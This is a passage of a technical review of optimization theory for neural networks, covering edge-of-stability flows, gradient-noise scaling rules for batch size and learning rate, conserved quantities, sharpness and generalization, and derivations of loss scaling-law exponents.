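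Physicists use the same kind of averaging for a pendulum whose pivot shakes rapidly up and down. The average effect of the shaking is an extra term in the pendulum's energy, and if the shaking is fast enough, the pendulum can balance upside down. An experimenter sets how hard the pivot shakes, but the size of the oscillation during training adjusts itself, much as a floor pushes up on a ball just hard enough to stop it from sinking. Cohen and colleagues point out that the equations for several unstable directions are of a type common in the mechanics of objects in contact.

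The central flow also explains why the loss can fluctuate and still fall in the long run. The weights bounce between the valley's walls, where the loss is higher than on the floor. With one unstable direction, the average loss during training exceeds the loss on the central flow by σ²/η. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never rises, and that it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. A larger η therefore moves the weights faster but confines them to a region of lower sharpness.

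### How closely the predicted paths matched

Cohen and colleagues tested six kinds of network. They trained a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer to classify 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, and an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba network to sort lists of eight numbers. They trained each network with squared error and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. After 10 to 15 ordinary steps, they ran the optimizer and its central flow side by side from the same weights.

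The central flow generally stayed close to the real path, while gradient flow drifted far from it once sharpness reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the network's outputs on individual examples and the variance of the bouncing in each unstable direction. During one stretch of the vision transformer's training, sharpness was at the limit in three directions and the weights moved erratically, but the predicted variance was accurate for all three.

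This is strong evidence of the third grade, because the researchers fitted no constant to these results. The central flow successfully predicts the path, the loss and the size of the oscillation, but it assumes the plateau at 2/η rather than predicting it. The calculation also takes far more compute than training does, because it needs the gradient, the sharpest directions and the third derivatives of the actual network at every point along the path.

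The central flow matches real training less closely as the learning rate increases, and at very high rates real training sometimes diverges midway, which the central flow never does. Very large spikes can push real training off the predicted path, and on some problems terms beyond the third derivative matter. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error, for reasons Cohen and colleagues could not explain. The approximation also often fails in networks with ReLU or other activation functions that have kinks. When the researchers gradually changed the smooth function GeLU into ReLU, the approximation became steadily less accurate.

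### What adaptive optimizers adapt to

The same method showed what RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, adapts to, which had been unclear. Engineers call RMSProp adaptive because, like Adam, it divides each gradient by its recent typical size.

Cohen and colleagues began with a simplified version in which all weights share one step size, η/√ν, where ν is a running average of the squared length of the gradient. If this step size exceeds 2/S, where S is the sharpness, the weights start to bounce. Bouncing makes the gradients larger, which raises ν and reduces the step size. It also lowers S through the third-derivative term. On average, the step size settles at 2/S, the largest stable value for the current sharpness, even though the optimizer doesn't measure the curvature.

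At the edge of stability, the learning rate η affects the step size only indirectly, through the strength of the sharpness penalty. A larger η strengthens the penalty, which often slows training at first by diverting some of the downhill motion, but later leads the weights to regions where longer steps are stable. If sharpness falls from 400 to 200, for example, the step size doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. Cohen and colleagues checked this by removing the penalty from the flow while keeping the rule for the step size. The altered flow moved into sharper regions, took shorter steps and was slower in the long run. Full RMSProp, which has a separate step size for each weight, gave similar results, although its central flow was somewhat less accurate than the one for gradient descent.

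Lower sharpness also affects what a network learns. Jiang and colleagues tracked the alignment between the neural tangent kernel and the labels in a four-layer network. During one six-step drop in sharpness, alignment rose by 0.029, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as sharpness rose. They used the central flow to test whether the link was causal, and found that adding the sharpness penalty to gradient flow also raised alignment. Whether low sharpness improves generalization is a separate question.

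### Competing flows and a common origin

The central flow averages out both the individual bounces and the cycles of rising and falling sharpness, so it cannot describe the turbulent period when a network first reaches the limit. It also assumes the plateau instead of deriving it. Several papers in 2026 tried to address these limitations.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. The rod's center moves according to the average of the gradients at its two ends, and a second equation governs its length. On the parabola, if Σ is the square of half the rod's length, that equation becomes

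dΣ/dt = (½η²S² − 2)Σ

The rod shrinks if S is below 2/η and grows if S is above it, so the limit follows from the model. Regis and Chewi also added a term that makes the loss flatter away from the minimum, L(θ) = ½Sθ² − ¼Qθ⁴. If S is slightly above the limit, the rod settles at Σ = (S − 2/η)/Q. With η = 0.01, S = 210 and Q = 10, this gives Σ = 1, so the weight should alternate between 1 and −1. It does, because the gradient at 1 is 210 − 10 = 200, and a step of 0.01 × 200 = 2 moves it to −1.

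Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on toy problems and about as accurate on networks, and it is cheaper to compute. Its weakness was the onset of instability. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, objected that Rod Flow's rule for the size of the oscillation misses self-stabilization at that stage, and proposed three equations instead. The center moves as in Rod Flow. The direction of the oscillation turns toward the sharpest direction. The size x of the oscillation follows

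dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

Here one training step corresponds to a time of η. In Marion's experiments, Edge Flow tracked gradient descent at least as well as the earlier models. It also reproduced the first overshoot of sharpness, the damped swings that followed and the accompanying spikes in the loss. Simulating it takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent at the coarsest setting, far less than the central flow needs. However, the user must choose a small initial oscillation to start the instability. The model also follows only one direction of oscillation at a time, whereas the central flow gives a variance for each direction.

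Berthier addressed a different weakness, the informal derivation of the central flow. The usual way to justify a continuous path is to let η go to zero, but the stability limit 2/η then goes to infinity and the network never reaches it. Berthier instead writes the loss as g + εh, where g forms a valley, h is the slope along its floor and ε is small. The weights then bounce at every step, sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over roughly 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, the path approaches the central flow. Berthier calls the results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, because the method matches terms of equal size without proving that the remainder stays small. The derivation must also assume that the limiting path never exceeds the stability limit, which Berthier notes can fail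 in artificial examples.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, then showed how the central flow and Rod Flow fit together. They started from a function of two sets of weights that Litman had recently introduced:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − |θ − θ′|²/(2η)

The gradient of A is zero exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. On the parabola, setting θ′ = −θ gives A = (S − 2/η)θ², which changes sign at the stability limit, S = 2/η. Moving the midpoint downhill on A and the half-distance between the points uphill gives a corrected Rod Flow that follows training through the onset of oscillation. Setting the size of the oscillation to whatever keeps the sharpness at the limit instead gives the central flow. Rod Flow averages over only the oscillation, while the central flow also averages over the slower cycles of sharpness,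 so the better choice depends on whether one wants to see those cycles.

The paper also derives central flows for optimizers with momentum, including Adam, which the 2024 work did not cover. In its experiments on representative networks, both kinds of flow tracked the optimizers from the stable period into the edge of stability.

### Where these theories stop

None of these flows explains why sharpness rises. They describe how gradient descent moves on a given loss, so they would apply equally to a loss unrelated to neural networks. Theorists have reproduced progressive sharpening in simple models, but Cohen and colleagues write that it remains theoretically unexplained. Without an explanation, nobody can calculate from the data and the network's design when sharpness will reach the limit or which layers will be responsible.

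The tests of the central flow used small networks because the flow takes a lot of compute to calculate. Cohen and colleagues expect it to hold for larger networks, since experimenters have seen no noticeable differences in the edge of stability itself on large image and translation datasets. This extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody has yet compared a predicted path with the training of a large language model.

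A more serious gap is that all these flows describe training on the full dataset at every step, whereas practitioners use small random batches. Experimenters have seen similar behavior with batches, and the reduction in curvature is even stronger. But existing calculations of the average path for batch training apply only when the learning rate is close to zero and the loss is already near its minimum. With random batches, the weights may not even oscillate around a single smooth path. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an equation might still predict the loss or the network's outputs when it cannot predict the weights.

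## Gradient noise, batch size and conserved quantities

Theorists model the random error that small batches add to each training step much as physicists model the random motion of a particle suspended in a liquid. This approach has produced useful rules for changing the batch size, although gradient noise differs from thermal noise in several ways.

### Learning rate divided by batch size

Suppose each batch contains B examples chosen at random, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. Averaging B independent gradients divides their variance by B, so one step is

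θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) + η(Σ/B)^½ z

where z is a random vector with mean zero and unit variance. Let each step take a time η. The noise then adds variance η²Σ/B per step, or (η/B)Σ per unit of time. If η is small, the steps merge into a stochastic differential equation:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) Σ^½ dW

Here dW is a random increment with variance dt, drawn independently at each step. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B, which *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls the temperature.

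On the parabola L = ½Sθ², with noise variance c per example, the weight keeps fluctuating around the minimum. Its variance levels off at about ηc/(2BS), where the pull toward the minimum balances the noise. The average loss is then about ηc/(4B), so doubling the temperature η/B doubles the loss.

Multiplying η and B by the same factor k leaves the equation unchanged. Each step then covers k times as much time in the equation, so training needs 1/k as many steps and processes the same number of examples. Under this linear scaling rule, an engineer who moves from batches of 256 to 1,024 should raise a learning rate of 0.1 to 0.4 and take a quarter as many steps.

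The rule is a retrodiction. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that engineers found it by experiment, while an early theoretical analysis wrongly suggested multiplying η by √k. In 2017 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues derived the correct rule from the differential equation. The derivation also shows where the rule should fail, because it treats k small steps as equivalent to one large step, which is reasonable only if the learning rate stays well below the stability limit. The rule therefore usually works for small batches and breaks down for large ones.

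### The square-root rule for Adam

Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. When noise dominates, that size is the noise level σ, which is proportional to 1/√B for batch size B. If the average gradient is g and the learning rate is η, then N steps move a weight by about Nηg/σ and add variance Nη². If B is multiplied by k and the number of steps is divided by k, η must be multiplied by √k to keep the variance the same. The average movement then also stays the same, because σ has fallen by a factor of √k.

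Adam's running averages must also cover the same number of examples as before, so the engineer multiplies 1 − β by k, where β is the fraction of an average that Adam keeps at each step. For k = 16, a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.004 and a β of 0.999 becomes 0.984.

Malladi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this square-root rule preserves the stochastic differential equation for Adam. When they increased the batch size from 256 to 8,192 for two image networks on CIFAR-10, performance changed by at most 3%. In larger experiments, test accuracy changed by at most 1.5% for image models, and perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, changed by at most 0.5 for language models. This is a success of the third grade because the researchers did not fit the exponent of ½ and the networks were realistic. However, others had already found a square-root rule by experiment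 for a relative of Adam.

The proof requires noise much larger than the average gradient. When the noise is much smaller, no stochastic differential equation of this kind can exist. The proof also assumes that extreme values are rare. Some experimenters have reported frequent extreme values, but their measurement method can give the same result for ordinary Gaussian noise in many dimensions, so the question remains open.

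Later results are mixed. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate grew as B^0.558, close to the square-root rule, for a language model trained on 10.4 billion tokens. But *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) found no rule for Muon that worked everywhere. It derived a linear rule from a stochastic differential equation and a square-root rule from a bound on how fast training converges, and compared them with hundreds of alternatives. The best rule for images scaled learning rates with √B, while the best one for language modeling kept learning rates fixed and raised weight decay in proportion to B. For language-model batches of a million tokens or more, both theoretical rules did worse than making no adjustment.

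Dang and colleagues explain this with an optimizer that moves each weight by a fixed amount η, using only the sign of its averaged gradient. If noise dominates, the sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, by a margin that grows in proportion to √B, where B is the batch size. Larger batches also mean fewer steps, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to √B to compensate. If the gradient dominates, the sign is already right. A larger batch then doesn't improve it, and the learning rate must grow in proportion to B. A network has directions of both kinds, so no single exponent suits all of them.

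They tested this by increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training a language model, using the square-root rule. They kept small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. Before the learning rate had decayed, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss over the next 134 million tokens. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3%. The result confirms where the extra loss arises, although the theory did not predict its size.

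### When a larger batch stops helping

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but eventually the extra accuracy has little value. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, estimated where this happens. Let G be the full gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. To second order, the expected loss after one step is

L − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

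where tr is again the sum of the diagonal entries. Minimizing over η gives

η = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

Here η_max is the best learning rate without noise, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Noise shrinks the best possible improvement in the loss by the same factor, 1 + B_noise/B. The best learning rate and the progress per step both grow in proportion to B when B is far below B_noise, as in the linear scaling rule, and grow little when B is far above it. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the noise scale reduces to tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. This simplified version takes little compute to measure.

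If the noise scale stays constant, the number of steps N and the number of examples E = BN needed to reach a given loss are

N = N_min(1 + B_noise/B) and E = E_min(1 + B/B_noise)

so that (N/N_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1. When B equals B_noise, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues call E_min/N_min the critical batch size. Suppose it is 1,000, with minimums of 10,000 steps and 10 million examples:

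| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image, language and game-playing tasks, where the largest useful batch ranged from thousands of examples or fewer to millions. The measured noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. This result meets the standard of the third grade, though at low precision, and is impressive given what they call the "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation.

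The simplified noise scale has predicted the critical batch size less well in language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started short runs with different batch sizes from checkpoints saved during training, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss after 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simplified noise scale underestimated these values by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

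*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller discrepancy in 433 training runs. The noise scale was too low for language and diffusion models and too high for image classifiers. The results disagree partly because the two studies used different definitions. Aach and colleagues looked for the batch size at which the overhead from less efficient steps exceeds 20%, while Merrill and colleagues asked only whether the loss recovers, which allows larger batches. Under McCandlish's original definition, the discrepancy for image classifiers largely disappeared. Unequal curvature may explain some of the rest, because the simplified formula assumes equal curvature. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simplified noise scale as "a useful intuition for the turnover, not an exact critical-batch estimator".

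McCandlish and colleagues predicted that the noise scale depends on a model's loss rather than directly on its size, and Aach and colleagues confirmed this for models of up to 1 billion parameters. Aach and colleagues also found that in some runs, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate barely changed how the noise scale evolved during training, as the square-root rule for Adam implies.

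Direct measurements can replace the noise scale in practice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses Zhang and colleagues' 2024 empirical law, in which the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. The law gives a batch size of about 0.4 million tokens for a 1-billion-token run and 4 million for a 152-billion-token run. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice during training as the critical value rose. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. This shows that the measurements are useful, but it does not confirm the theory of the noise scale, which Merrill and colleagues had found unreliable.

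### Why gradient noise is not heat

In a liquid at a fixed temperature, molecules jostle a particle equally strongly in every direction and at every place. If gradient noise were also uniform in this way, with variance c, the weights would eventually visit each point with a probability proportional to e^(−2L/(cT)), where T = η/B. This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with the loss L in place of energy.

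Real gradient noise depends on direction. On the parabola, the average excess loss due to noise was ηc/(4B), so a direction with 100 times the noise variance has 100 times the excess loss, as if its temperature were 100 times higher. The noise also depends on the values of the weights. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that in language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the variance of the gradient at randomly shifted weights grew with distance from the initial weights.

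Training may also end before the weights reach equilibrium. In a direction with curvature S, reaching it takes roughly 1/(ηS) steps, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001, that is 10 steps for S = 100 but a million steps for S = 0.001. Sharp directions can therefore reach equilibrium while flat ones are still far from it, and the equilibrium shifts as the weights move. Some quantities settle, including the size of the weights under weight decay, but this does not mean the whole network is in equilibrium.

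### Laws of thermodynamics for language models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, apply the idea only to the sharp directions, in which the weights bounce between steep valley walls. The average loss from this bouncing is proportional to the learning rate η and does not depend on the walls' steepness. They identify this with the equipartition theorem, under which every vibration in a body has the same average energy, regardless of stiffness. The result assumes that the noise is equally strong in all these directions, which real training does not guarantee.

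Several of the other laws are new names for familiar quantities:

- "Heat capacity" is the slope of the loss against the learning rate.
- The "first law" divides the loss into a part from the valley floor and a part from the walls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this alone gives no quantitative description.
- "Fourier's law" of heat conduction describes how the variance on a parabola approaches its new value exponentially after a change in learning rate. The "second law" is the observation that it does not go past that value.

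The framework also makes testable claims, including that the final loss should rise linearly with the final learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to different final values. Over the higher values, the loss followed 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final learning rate. This is weak evidence, because both numbers are fitted and many smooth curves look straight over a limited range. From the slope, they inferred that the valley has about 5 million steep directions, but they did not count them independently. At low final learning rates the loss rose again, which they attribute to lowering the learning rate too fast to maintain equilibrium.

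A more distinctive result is the best way to lower the learning rate. Choosing each step on a parabola to minimize the next variance makes 1/variance grow by a fixed amount per step. The engineer should therefore halve the learning rate at once and then reduce it as

ηₜ = (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), where t_h = 2/(ηS)

Simulations on a 10,000-dimensional parabola confirmed the formula, which is a test of the second grade. For language models the formula is a retrodiction, because Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that schedules of roughly this shape beat the usual ones. They also found that, for a fixed final learning rate, GPT-2's loss depended mainly on the sum of the learning rates over the run. This result follows from gradient flow along the valley floor, without thermodynamics.

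### Conserved quantities

Gradient noise vanishes entirely in the directions associated with a network's symmetries. Let a be the vector of weights entering a ReLU unit and b the vector of weights leaving it. Multiplying a by a factor slightly above 1 and dividing b by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope in that direction is zero:

a · ∇ₐL − b · ∇_bL = 0

Under gradient flow, |a|² − |b|² changes at the rate −2(a · ∇ₐL − b · ∇_bL). The symmetry makes this rate zero, so |a|² − |b|² stays constant, as p² − q² did in the two-layer linear network. The symmetry holds for every example separately, so the gradient on a random batch has no component along (a, −b) either.

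Other symmetries lead to other conserved quantities. Batch normalization rescales a unit's input to a standard size, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights w by a positive constant doesn't change the normalized input, and gradient flow conserves their length |w|. Adding the same constant to all of a network's outputs doesn't change the probabilities that softmax computes from them, so gradient flow also conserves certain sums of weights in the last layer.

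Finite steps break these laws in a calculable way. Before batch normalization, the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step therefore increases |w|² by η²|g|². With |w| = 10, η = 0.1 and |g| = 1, the increase is 0.01 per step. If |g| stayed the same, |w|² would double from 100 to 200 in 10,000 steps. Weight decay of strength λ pulls the other way. Together they give

|w(t)|² = e^(−2λt)|w(0)|² + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−τ)) |g(τ)|² dτ

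where t is the number of steps multiplied by η. The sums conserved by softmax simply decay as e^(−λt), whatever the data.

Daniel Kunin and colleagues published these equations in 2021 and tested them on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network. They trained it on the Tiny ImageNet dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. Their account for the Stanford AI Lab shows individual weights moving erratically while the predicted combinations follow smooth curves that match the theory almost perfectly. This is one of the most precise successes of the third grade, and it comes from a practical network without simplified layers. However, the plotted runs had no weight decay, so they mainly test the finite-step term. The prediction also requires gradients measured during the run, and it covers only a few combinations of weights, not what the network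 learns.

### Do flat minima generalize better?

Experimenters have repeatedly found that larger learning rates and smaller batches lead to solutions with lower curvature, as Simon and colleagues recount. The sharpness penalty in the central flow suggests why, because noise makes the weights bounce too. If the curvature across a valley is S(y) at position y along the floor, and the bouncing has variance ηc/(2BS), the penalty's push is

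−(ηc/4B) S′(y)/S(y)

The effective force from gradient noise points toward lower curvature and grows with the temperature η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. A popular claim is that flat minima generalize better because small changes in the weights affect the loss less there.

The symmetries that give conserved quantities also show that low sharpness alone cannot explain why a network generalizes, an objection Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017. For example, if a network outputs the product of its two weights, u and v, and its loss is ½(uv − 1)², then every point with uv = 1 is a minimum with sharpness u² + v². The sharpness is 2 at u = v = 1 but about 100 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, even though both networks compute the same function and therefore have the same test error. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can likewise change its sharpness without changing any output.

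Training can find a flatter minimum just by rescaling the weights. With η = 0.1, the stability limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first minimum but not at the second. In *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) used the central flow to calculate what happens at the limit in this two-weight network. Gradient flow conserves u² − v², but oscillations at the limit shrink it toward zero, and their simulations matched the predicted rate. For a given product uv, reducing this difference lowers the sharpness without changing the output.

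Despite this objection, sharpness could still indicate which function a network has learned when the comparison is limited to networks trained from similar initial weights, because gradient descent does not choose among rescaled networks at random. Testing this would require a measure of flatness that rescaling cannot change, or an experiment that varies curvature while holding other effects of learning rate and batch size fixed. The evidence that noise reduces curvature is therefore stronger than the evidence that lower curvature causes better generalization.

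## Predicting how loss falls with data, time and model size

Before a company pays for a large training run, its engineers predict the loss by training smaller models, fitting a curve to their losses and extending it. The curve is usually close to a power law, and theorists have tried to explain why and to calculate how steep it should be.

### Fitting an exponent and deriving one

For a model trained on D tokens of text, the power law is

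L(D) = E + B/D^α

E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much data the model is trained on, because text is partly unpredictable. B/D^α is the reducible loss, and α is the scaling exponent. Halving the reducible loss takes ten times as much data if α = 0.3 and a hundred times as much if α = 0.15.

Researchers fit the exponent α by adjusting it, along with E and B, until the curve matches measured losses. The fitted curve may forecast a larger run well, but that would not favor one explanation over another. Deriving α requires calculating it from the text or the network, without using the loss curve.

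The fitted exponent is sensitive to the value of E, which nobody knows beforehand. Suppose the loss falls from 3 to 2 as the dataset grows tenfold. If E is 0, the exponent is 0.18. If E is 1, the reducible loss has halved and the exponent is 0.30. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found that leaving out E nearly halved the model-size exponent for Pythia, a family of open language models. In the best-known fit, based on the Chinchilla experiments, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reported a data exponent of 0.28. Another group later fitted the same experiments and got 0.37.

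Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed an early derivation of how loss falls with data and model size in 2020, and Yasaman Bahri and colleagues developed the approach further. If the inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface and D examples are spread over it, neighboring examples are about D^(−1/d) apart. A network that interpolates linearly between them makes errors proportional to the square of this distance, so its squared error falls as D^(−4/d), or D^(−0.2) when d = 20. The same argument works for the number of parameters. The argument is hard to apply to language because sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious smooth surface. The kernel theory of wide networks also gives exponents, but it assumes that the network's features stay fixed.

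### How far back a model can learn to look

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the data exponent from two properties of text. They assumed that a model can use a distant token only after seeing enough text to detect that the token matters.

Let C(n) be a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Its entry for a pair of tokens is the probability that the second appears n places after the first, minus the probability expected if the two tokens were independent. The largest singular value of C(n) measures the strongest correlation at distance n. In real text, this value falls roughly as n^(−β).

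A sample of D tokens gives only an estimate of C(n), with random errors of about 1/√D. A correlation stands out from this noise if n^(−β) is larger than about 1/√D. The greatest distance at which the model can detect one is therefore

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

What the model gains by looking further back depends on the conditional entropy Hₙ. This is the average uncertainty about the next token that remains after making perfect use of the previous n tokens. It falls toward a limit H_∞, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law:

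Hₙ − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

Suppose the model makes nearly perfect use of the tokens within distance n* and no use of those beyond it. Its loss is then about the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting the formula for n* gives

L(D) − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The derivation requires the model to learn to use nearby tokens faster than it extends its range to more distant ones. If the remaining error on nearby tokens falls as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail this condition, so the γ/(2β) formula should apply only to networks that learn features well.

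They tested it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Data needed to look twice as far back | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| Resulting fall in reducible loss | 20% | 17% |
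| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, first eight points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

### What the tests measured

Cagnetta and colleagues obtained β by counting pairs of tokens, without using a network. In WikiText, the correlations between tokens fall with distance in two stages, with different slopes. The team used only distances up to 32 tokens, because the models did not use context beyond that range.

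They estimated γ from trained language models, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n and they could not obtain γ by counting. They trained the models on increasing amounts of text and recorded the loss separately for each context length. This loss cannot fall below Hₙ, and for short contexts it stopped changing as they added data. They took γ from the slope of the loss against context length in the model trained on the most text. GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers gave consistent values, as did Mamba, a different kind of network. For WikiText, however, the central estimate rests on only three context lengths.

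The prediction therefore depends on trained models, including one trained on the largest dataset. It is not circular, because γ describes how loss changes with context length for a fixed amount of data, while the predicted exponent describes how loss changes with the amount of data. The formula has no parameters fitted to the learning curve, so the result qualifies for the third grade, a parameter-free prediction measured in a realistic network.

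The table gives the measured exponents as 95% confidence intervals. When the fit included 12 points for TinyStories, the interval dropped to 0.149–0.175, mostly below the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the curve to flatten as the model's reach approaches the longest context it can process. An irreducible loss would also flatten it. The team estimated both γ and the measured exponents by fitting straight lines to the total loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting an irreducible loss. As the example of a loss falling from 3 to 2 shows, this can make an exponent much too low. Prediction and measurement can still be compared fairly because both used the same convention, but the values may not be comparable with exponents from other studies.

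The theory also predicts that plotting n^γ Lₙ against D/n^(2β), where Lₙ is the loss with n tokens of context, gives the same curve for every n. Physicists call this a scaling collapse. The curves for the GPT-2-style models did coincide on both datasets. On TinyStories, the agreement became visibly worse when β or γ was set outside a narrow range around its measured value.

The LLaMA-style model was an exception. Its curves coincided best when β was between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 obtained by counting. A β of 0.65 would imply a learning-curve exponent of 0.25, but the model's learning curve was compatible with 0.185. The two tests therefore support different values of β, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

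They also checked the assumption about nearby tokens. For contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, the remaining error fell faster than D^(−0.185), as the derivation requires.

All these tests were small. The standard GPT-2-style model had about 98 million parameters, and the largest of that type had 600 million. Even when trained on the most data, the models used only the preceding few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current language models learn from trillions of tokens and can process contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

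Other evidence suggests that the entropy assumption holds at longer range. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that four models' average uncertainty about books and scientific papers kept falling as the context doubled 12 times. The information that one stretch of text gives about the next grew as a power of its length, with exponents between 0.56 and 0.66. If Hₙ − H_∞ falls as n^(−γ), that exponent should equal 1 − γ, which puts γ between 0.34 and 0.44. The irreducible entropy, H_∞, cancels out of this measure, which may be why these values of γ are higher than those for TinyStories and WikiText, though the texts also differ.

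### Exponents that would not depend on the text

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of texts and network designs. They propose

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is width and ℓ is depth. L₀ is the irreducible loss. In this view, the text and the design affect only the coefficients c. Physicists use the word universality for a similar situation, in which very different materials share the same exponents near a phase transition. Liu and Gore present their version as a hypothesis that needs more testing. Each term has its own mechanism.

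**Training time.** A language model ends with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must make the spread of the scores, b, large. In physics, softmax is the Boltzmann distribution, and 1/b plays the role of temperature.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a one-layer student network learning from a teacher whose outputs are sharply peaked. They assumed that the student's weights already point in the right direction and only need to grow. The student is then unsure mainly when its two highest scores are close together, which happens for a fraction of inputs proportional to 1/b. The loss is therefore proportional to 1/b, and its slope to 1/b². Gradient flow gives

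db/dτ ∝ 1/b², so that b ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Halving the reducible loss takes eight times as much training time. The calculation assumes nothing about the data except that the right answers are sharply peaked. It holds while the student's scores are widely spread but still much less spread than the teacher's.

Simulations of the one-layer model showed the predicted slope, and b grew with an exponent of 0.38, close to one third. The slope also appeared with added layers and with images of handwritten digits. In the Pythia language models, the loss also fell with an exponent close to one third. The spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate at first, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weights were by then rotating instead of growing. They saw the same behavior in the one-layer model with weight decay, but could not derive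 the exponent for it. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on attention, which also contains softmax functions. Late in training, the spread of the attention scores kept growing with an exponent of one third.

Language models represent many more features, such as words and concepts, than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it forces the vectors for different features to overlap. In m dimensions, the average squared overlap of many well-spread unit vectors is about 1/m. If the loss comes from this overlap, doubling the model's width m halves the loss.

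*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this in a small network that compresses and reconstructs a list of features, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the exponent depended on how quickly feature frequencies fell. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions, although not for very uneven ones. Changing the superposition therefore changed the scaling as the geometry suggests, although this was a simplified model. Across four families of real language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The models in those families also get deeper as they get wider, so this exponent does not isolate the effect of width.

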